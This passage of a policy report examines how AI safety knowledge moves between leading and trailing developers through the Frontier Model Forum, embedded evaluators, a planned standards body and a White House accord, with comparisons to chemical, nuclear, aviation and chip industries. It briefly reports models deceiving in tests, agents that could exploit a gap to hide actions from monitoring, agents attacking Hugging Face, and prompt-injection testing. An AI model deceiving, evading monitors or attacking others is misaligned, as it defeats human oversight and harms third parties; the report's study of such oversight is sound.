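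Computing power is rarely the obstacle. In the joint exercise, Anthropic averaged its misuse scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The model under test produced half of those turns, about 26,000, which any company that sells an AI service could afford. Skilled people are scarcer. Anthropic's staff read transcripts as well as relying on automatic summaries, and OpenAI found its grading errors through extensive manual inspection. Anthropic also ran its main auditing agent on a special version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, so an outsider would have to find its own substitute.

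Leaders cannot safely publish every test. Questions that reveal whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also help someone trying to build one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions plans to share tools and other materials that are too sensitive for public release. Only laggards inside a trusted group could receive these materials.

Tests do not by themselves make a model more capable, but some help a company sell it. For instance, a test that counts needless refusals shows a developer where its product is irritating customers.

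### Safety methods that became products

Training methods can have a much larger commercial effect, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula, which they saw as a safety problem. People compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict which clip people will prefer, and the system trains to earn high scores from that model. The group taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons.

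OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The method made the models easier to control and also much more useful, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI had used RLHF to build ChatGPT.

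Rivals could read both papers. Meta, which then trailed OpenAI in capability, used RLHF for the chat version of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, after collecting more than a million human judgements. Published safety research clearly helped a laggard in this case, making its product better as well as safer. But Meta could pay for the judgements and had the staff to use them. A small developer with the same two papers would have known the method but lacked most of the resources to apply it.

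Reasoning may be a more recent example of a method that improves both capabilities and safety. OpenAI wrote that the joint exercise highlighted the value of reasoning "both in overall capabilities and in alignment and safety". The evidence that it improves safety is mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, Claude Opus 4 deceived more often with reasoning on, and Claude resisted one kind of jailbreak better without it. A consortium that tried to share only safety knowledge would find such a method hard to classify.

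Other safeguards, such as filters, improve safety but do little to improve the product. A filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks harmless requests, so a laggard has little commercial reason to adopt one, even if a leader gives away the design. Laggards most want methods that improve their products, and leaders have the most reason to keep those to themselves. Voluntary sharing may therefore mostly supply knowledge that laggards are slow to use.

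### Evaluators who work inside several companies

Outside evaluators can carry safety practices between companies that share nothing directly, and they already spread tests this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside assessments of GPT-5. SecureBio is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so both companies now receive its judgement of what counts as dangerous.

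Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

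OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will run two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

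METR therefore has agreements with both companies, and at least one individual has also worked with both. In a table from July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) credited Anthropic with giving employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research. A year later, Greenblatt was one of the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

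External evaluators can carry safety practices from one developer to another even if they keep every secret. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators cannot show OpenAI's code to anyone else, but they now know what kind of gap to look for and would presumably check for it at the next company they visit. That company would need less absorptive capacity than usual because the evaluators find the flaw, although its own engineers would still have to repair it.

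*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Two measures under discussion were having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered only individuals, METR could still learn from both companies through different people, whereas a ban on whole organisations would prevent most of this sharing.

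Limits on disclosure restrict what everyone else learns. After the pilot, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. Anthropic also grants evaluators different rights, in three tiers. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, needs approval to publish.

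Assessors have less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Much practical knowledge probably moves through informal conversation. Staff may also be wary of such conversation because two of the researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account.

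So far, only two companies, both leaders, have evaluators inside, and they benefit first. That could change, because Google, Meta and xAI also committed to independent evaluation in the White House accord of September 2026. If METR or a similar group went to xAI, a company with weak safety practice could benefit from experience gained at Anthropic without joining a consortium. However, there are only a handful of such groups, and most are small non-profits, so the last developers to get evaluators may wait a long time.

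### Who is better placed to use each kind

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence in this section, since nobody has measured how much each kind of knowledge helps different firms.

| Knowledge | How easily it transfers | What the recipient needs | Effect on capability or sales | Who is better placed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | Very easily, but they go stale | A security team | Almost none | Leaders and laggards inside the group, about equally |
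| Records of known weaknesses | Easily; the fix is harder | Staff who can retrain a model | Little | Leaders fix more per warning; safety laggards have more to fix |
| Results of testing a rival's model | Directly to the tested firm | Staff who can retrain, and willingness to hold written warnings | Little for the tested firm; the tester learns about a rival | Whichever firm is weaker on the failure tested, if it can retrain |
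| Published tests and datasets | Easily, with errors on unfamiliar models | Experienced testers, modest computing power | Little, except tests of needless refusals | Leaders, though laggards outside the group can use them too |
| Filters and similar safeguards | Moderately; they need adapting | Engineers, and computing power for every request | Often a cost | Leaders with many users |
| Training methods such as RLHF | The idea easily, the data and skill slowly | Large teams, human judgements, computing power | Often large | Rich capability laggards; small ones gain much less |
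| Practice carried by embedded evaluators | Through people, within confidentiality limits | Willingness to admit evaluators, and staff to make repairs | Little | Leaders so far; laggards if evaluators reach them |

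## Who is admitted and who is left outside

A trailing developer inside the Frontier Model Forum receives warnings that its rivals paid to produce, while one outside gets only what the members publish and may find that they are also cooperating against it. The plan for SAFA and an accord that six companies signed at the White House both emerged in September 2026, each with a different set of participants. xAI signed the accord but does not belong to the Forum, while Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign.

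### Admission to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has three published criteria for members:

- Capability: the firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- Safety record: it must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations.
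- Contribution: it must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The capability criterion probably keeps out few serious developers. The Forum's definition of a frontier model lets a firm trail the best by several months, so the strongest open-weight developers could probably qualify. The safety criterion is harder to meet. The Future of Life Institute urged DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, so in July 2026 all four would have struggled to show the required guidelines. xAI had a framework but received a failing grade. Moonshot, Cohere and Nvidia are also outside the Forum. The criteria do not exclude Chinese companies, and the Forum does not appear to have said whether any of these firms has applied.

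The Forum therefore admits firms that trail on capability more readily than firms that trail on safety, which have the most to learn. In the earlier example, a leader with 10 findings and a laggard with 4 had 11 distinct findings between them. Suppose a third firm has only 1 finding, which the leader already has. If the two members admit it, the newcomer gains 10 findings and they gain none. As an exchange of knowledge, this is a bad deal for the members, who also have to trust one more company with descriptions of flaws they may not yet have fixed. They have a reason to admit the newcomer only if they fear what its models might do.

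Strict criteria could still help outsiders indirectly if firms improved their safety practice to qualify. The evidence for this is weak, since no company has joined since May 2024. The criteria apply at entry and include no later review. Safety rankings can change quickly, as those of xAI and Meta did, but a member keeps its access if its practice slips, and an outsider that improves has to apply.

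The Forum plans to pilot sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, but the pilot had no announced participant by the end of July 2026. Participants would have a status between member and outsider. A firm in the pilot could gain a lot while giving up little, because it would receive warnings without having to meet every condition of membership. It would presumably have to accept the same limits as members on how it used them.

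### Cooperation against distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make a small, cheap version of a large one. A developer can also copy a rival's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without its developer having to repeat the research behind it. Leading US companies forbid such copying in their terms of use, so a copier has to hide, for instance by spreading its questions over many accounts.

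Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect attempts to copy their models. They can probably see more together than alone. A copier with accounts at all three may look like an ordinary heavy customer to each, but similar questions reaching all three in the same week are harder to explain as ordinary use.

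Anthropic had made the most detailed accusation that February. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its access restrictions, including through third-party services that disguised where requests came from.

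Anthropic's figures measure traffic, not how much the other companies' models learned from it. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Outsiders cannot easily check the attribution because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also competes with the accused firms and wants stronger US measures against distillation.

The three accused firms have said little in public, and none appears to have published a detailed answer to Anthropic's numbers. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in its *Nature* paper of September 2025, which included R1's safety tests. The company said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. That reply concerns an older model and a different accuser.

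Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem, not just a commercial one, because copied models may lack safeguards. This is plausible, since whoever copies a model chooses which questions to ask it and has little reason to collect refusals. The developer's filters are also separate programs, so the model's answers do not transfer them. The copy could therefore have some of the original's skill at hacking or biology but few of its restraints.

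There is some evidence that these models have weak safeguards, but none that copying is the reason. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did far worse than Google's Gemini 4 models when Gray Swan planted malicious instructions in prompts. Moonshot may have spent less on safety, which a company that trained its model without copying could also do. If the main worry is weak safeguards at Chinese developers, helping them build better ones would address it more directly than stopping them from copying. The leaders have tried to stop the copying but, as far as anyone has reported, have not helped with safeguards.

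The leader's rule, which compares the fall in accident risk with the market position the leader gives up, helps to explain why. When OpenAI warns Anthropic about a suspected copier, it gives up almost nothing and may gain, because the copier also competes with OpenAI. Such cooperation benefits the leader even if it has no effect on safety. It also fits the Forum's information-sharing agreement fairly well, since one of the three agreed categories covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models. An exchange set up for safety can therefore also protect a lead in capability without anyone breaking its rules.

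This is the clearest publicly known case of leading developers acting together against laggards. If it works, the excluded firms lose a cheap way to catch up. Some members also trail in capability. Meta, for instance, was just behind Moonshot on Artificial Analysis' knowledge-work test. These members benefit too, because they have their own models to protect and because rivals close behind would find it harder to overtake them.

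### The plan for SAFA

The idea behind SAFA came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed a US body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, that would check the strongest models before their public release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding, since the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

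*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published by The Information, reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay appeared. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese report that relays The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of what happened to the companies' earlier plan for federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

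As planned in September, SAFA would have four functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before companies deploy their models
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, and some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. Stan noted that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

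People under discussion to lead it included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump AI adviser; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. Barnes would be a well-informed but slightly awkward choice, because METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI and would presumably want certification from the body she advised.

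As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but neither the three companies nor any major outlet appears to have confirmed it. The companies' target was the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The most important open question for laggards is which models SAFA will cover. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluation, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine coverage, and its choice could change the list greatly because companies rank differently on different tests. A threshold at the level of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the knowledge-work test would cover xAI, Meta and Moonshot, whereas one on the broader Intelligence Index could leave them out.

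Outside the first round, Meta would avoid the cost of evaluation and any delay to its releases. But the first firms evaluated will probably shape the process, since early evaluations show which tests work, and Meta would later have to meet standards that three competitors had fitted to their own models. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers in particular would have little part in writing its rules. Someone who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum worried instead that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public concern without solving the problem.

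Open-weight developers have a more technical reason to care who writes the tests. A closed model's developer can put filters around it, and a test of the whole system counts them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, so its developer has to make the model itself refuse, which is harder. Standards written by three companies whose main models are closed might reasonably count filters as a safeguard, and an open-weight model could then fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities would pass. That failure would reflect a real risk, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But an open-weight developer in the working group would be more likely to ask for tests that its models could pass with a different kind of safeguard.

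### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report on SAFA. Trump has directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Unlike SAFA, the accord commits each company to supervise itself. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

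The main author of the AI industry pledge was Zuckerberg, whose company SAFA planned to leave out of its first round. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the White House lunch and that Huang gathered support for it. They were also the two executives reported to have opposed the earlier plan for a public-private regulator. Whatever their motives, they showed that a rich, well-connected laggard does not have to accept the leaders' arrangement and can help write another, which few other laggards could do.

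The Accord has four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. The original text had no dates, but the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (CNA, 2026; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What each company commits to | Date agreed on 3 December |
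|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an assessment |
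| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are loose. Each company could meet the January deadline with "minimum internal standards" it wrote itself, and the board meeting is only an aim. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Trump's AI Accord*, points out that the Accord creates no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and does not say what an auditor must test. Trump called it "morally binding". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had warned in September about barriers to entry, is a vice-chair of the task force that met the companies.

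The Accord probably requires the least new work from the leaders. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the signatories already did, or had already promised, some of what it contains. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* cites Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both recently said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. For xAI, which has a failing safety grade, the same four layers could mean more new work and more improvement, if it takes them seriously.

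The four layers involve no exchange of knowledge, since each company remains responsible for its own models. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the most important part of the text, mainly because of its bearing on antitrust law. The meetings also matter for who receives safety knowledge, because they would bring xAI, which belongs to neither the Forum nor the SAFA working group, together with the three companies that have the highest safety grades. How much xAI learns will depend on whether the meetings deal with methods or only with wording.

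The three arrangements overlap as follows.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Founding members | Planning it | Signed |
| Meta | Member since 2024 | Not expected in the first round | Signed |
| Microsoft | Founding member | No reported role | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Member since 2024 | No reported role | Attended, did not sign |
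| xAI, Nvidia | Outside | No reported role | Signed |
| Mistral, Cohere | Outside | No reported role | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Outside | No reported role | Did not sign |

The only companies in all three of the Accord, the Forum and SAFA are those with the highest safety grades, which are also among the most capable. Trailing US companies are in one or two, and the European, Canadian and Chinese developers in the table are in none. That is partly because the Accord is an agreement with the US government, but the Forum and SAFA are private and could admit them. The gains from sharing inside these groups therefore go to leaders and a few large laggards, regardless of which gain more.

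Companies can also stay out by choice. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the White House when the six signed. Microsoft and Amazon lose little by not signing, because they already receive warnings through the Forum.

### What each arrangement costs a small developer

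The Frontier Model Forum's fees would not stop most developers from joining. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year averaged $500,000 for each of its six members, or $1.5 million over the three years a new member must commit to. The Forum has not published how it divides the fees among members. In the earlier example, pooling gave a laggard 7 findings that would each have cost $1 million to produce. At $500,000 a year, membership would pay for itself if the laggard could use about 7% of what it received.

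Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Before applying, a firm needs safety reviews that can stop a release, and people outside the release team to run them. After joining, it needs someone who can read a jailbreak report, judge whether it applies to the firm's own models and get a fix made. A firm without such people fails the admission test, and would gain little from membership even if the Forum waived the test.

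The Accord would be harder on a small developer because the second layer checks the first, and that checking takes staff. Suppose a developer has 15 safety staff and assigns 4 to the internal team, 2 to giving the auditor access and answers, and 2 to writing the standards and the roadmap. More than half of them are then checking and documenting instead of building safeguards. A leader with 500 safety staff could assign three times as many people to the same tasks and still use less than 5% of its safety staff. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold because much of the work does not shrink with company size. A small firm's board may also consist of founders and investors, with few independent members to put on a committee.

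Auditors are also scarce. All the signatories have the same 31 December deadline, and only a handful of organisations have evaluated frontier models from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with several of these organisations, and the Accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so the two companies may need to do nothing more. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have to find someone in under a month. They could hire an ordinary auditing firm, which would know how to check that a company follows its own procedures but might not notice a missing test. If SAFA later certifies auditors, some of those chosen now may not qualify.

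For now, no small developer bears any of these costs, because every signatory is a large company or part of one and the Accord binds nobody else. Many founders are glad of this. The Los Angeles Times reported that founders and investors at a San Francisco event in October said the government's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law", citing the freedom it gives the companies and the gap of weeks between model generations.

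The costs could still spread to firms that never signed. The Accord's text acknowledges that lawmakers may one day write its four layers into law, and business customers could begin asking for an auditor's report before then. A small developer would then need the same kind of team, auditor and committee as Google, unless the law exempted small firms as Anthropic's June proposals did. It would also have missed the meetings where the six signatories worked out what those duties involve.

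## What happened in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, airlines and chip makers set up schemes to cooperate with their rivals long before AI developers did. Most of these schemes concerned safety, while those in semiconductors and Japanese industry concerned research. Economists have compared members with non-members over many years for chemicals and research consortia, but nobody has yet done this for the Frontier Model Forum. The evidence on nuclear power and aviation is mostly case histories and national trends, and there is very little evidence on cybersecurity.

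### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to win back trust. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several US industries, notes that trade associations impose such codes only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or untrustworthy.

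The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main US trade association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The CMA could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the late 1990s. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

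In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other chemical firms. They used 1987 to 1996 data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register in which US factories must report emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than the estimate counted as dirty for its type, and a firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by size.

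Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that made little besides chemicals were the most likely to join, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms that polluted more than others of their type also joined more often. King and Lenox had expected this because such firms had more to learn and because membership worked like insurance, letting a firm argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

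On the relative score, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, although the gap is no longer statistically significant when the comparison controls for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox also measured how much faster total emissions fell each year after Responsible Care began. The table adds up their estimates for members and non-members, in percentage points a year.

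| Unit compared | Non-members' speed-up after 1990 | Members' speed-up after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, controlling for fixed differences between them | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, controlling for fixed differences between them | 19.3 | 10.7 |

Members hardly sped up when measured by firm, and sped up roughly half as much as non-members when measured by plant. So the programme did not necessarily make its members worse, but there is no sign that it made them better than they would have been without it.

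One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the firms that had stayed out. Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and that large companies had already made the easy reductions and found further ones harder. The estimates also account for only a small part of the changes in firms' emissions. The codes covered more than emissions, so the programme could have reduced accidents without this study detecting it.

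Poor environmental performers gained the most in reputation, because membership made them look like everybody else. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". The more advanced firms seem to have learned more. A 1995 study of 16 plants by Nash and Jennifer Howard, cited by King and Lenox, found that the programme most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme of their own, and that information moved more easily among them. This is close to what the theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

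Adverse selection is the problem of the wrong firms joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of three obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, which here means joining and then making no effort. The paper draws partly on a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash, which compared four trade-association programmes. It found that more polluting firms tended to join where a programme had no explicit sanctions, and that a credible threat of expulsion discouraged them.

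In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to King and Lenox that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

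### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, so the industry has no laggards outside the group.

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team visits each plant about every two years, watches people work and grades the plant on a five-point scale. Many of the inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other operators. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare when they meet each year, which embarrasses the executive whose plant ranks last. Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO. The title refers to the operators' belief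 that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry.

A poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is expensive as well as embarrassing. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes these grades into account when it sets premiums, so operators of badly run plants pay more. Since 1975 US law has also required all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. The law therefore gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants, whereas the danger that AI developers share is a matter of debate.

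The federal regulator strengthens INPO's influence over nuclear plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed to involve the Commission, but a chief executive who ignored INPO's advice had to consider that it might.

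According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Consistent with that, US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, though output measures reliability and is only an indirect measure of safety. All operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Stricter federal rules after Three Mile Island, better equipment and the closure of weak plants also contributed to the improvement. The case for INPO is therefore good but less rigorous than the case against Responsible Care.

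Weak plants probably gained the most knowledge, since they had the most findings to fix. Strong operators gained protection from the effects of an accident at another company's plant. They also learned from inspections, since an engineer who spends two weeks inspecting another company's reactor learns how that company solved the same problems. Of the industry schemes here, INPO is the clearest example of both sides gaining.

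INPO's conditions were unusual, though. King and Lenox point out that it involved few companies and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. For most of INPO's early history, a US utility sold electricity in its own territory at prices that state regulators approved. A utility in Ohio lost no customers when one in Georgia ran its reactor better, so helping a laggard did almost nothing to weaken the leader's market position.

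### Aviation: reporting and pooled data

Airlines are a harder test, since they compete for the same passengers on the same routes. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study aviation and nuclear power using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in governing frontier AI, and they make recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and to national regulators. Because they chose industries where consortia had been key to improving safety, their study is useful for finding out what a successful scheme looks like, but it cannot show how often such schemes fail. In the chemical industry, for example, an impressive-looking scheme did poorly.

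US aviation has two kinds of voluntary sharing. In the older kind, individuals report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before it passes the reports to the FAA. The FAA will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives people a reason to report.

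The newer kind of sharing pools data from whole organisations. In 1997 industry, labour and government bodies, including the FAA and NASA, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how the team looked for trends in data and user reports to find hazards before they caused accidents. Before that, the industry had learned mostly from crashes. According to the FAA, the team's work, new aircraft and regulations together cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It is unclear how much of that came from sharing, because cockpit warning systems also improved during that decade.

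Pooling safety data helps small airlines more than large ones. Suppose a dangerous combination of events happens once in 100,000 flights. An airline with 20,000 flights a year will see it about once every five years, and may take it for a freak occurrence. A group of airlines with 10 million flights a year will see it 100 times a year. The largest airline in the group, with perhaps 2 million flights, already sees it 20 times a year, so it learns much less from the others. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare event. Small AI developers are in a similar position with new attacks, because they have fewer users and fewer attackers to learn from.

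Airlines compete on fares and schedules but seldom advertise that they are safer than a rival, because raising the subject would probably frighten their own passengers too. Some AI developers use safety as a selling point, so a leader in safety practice has more to lose by sharing what it knows than a leading airline does.

### Semiconductors: SEMATECH

SEMATECH, the best-known US research consortium, began as an alliance of firms that were losing market share to Japanese chip makers, whose share of the world market had grown rapidly in the early 1980s. Fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology. Its annual budget was about $200 million, just under half of it from the US Department of Defense.

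Each member had to pay SEMATECH 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5% of them, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical employees in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that executives of smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. A small member would also have had little influence over the research agenda.

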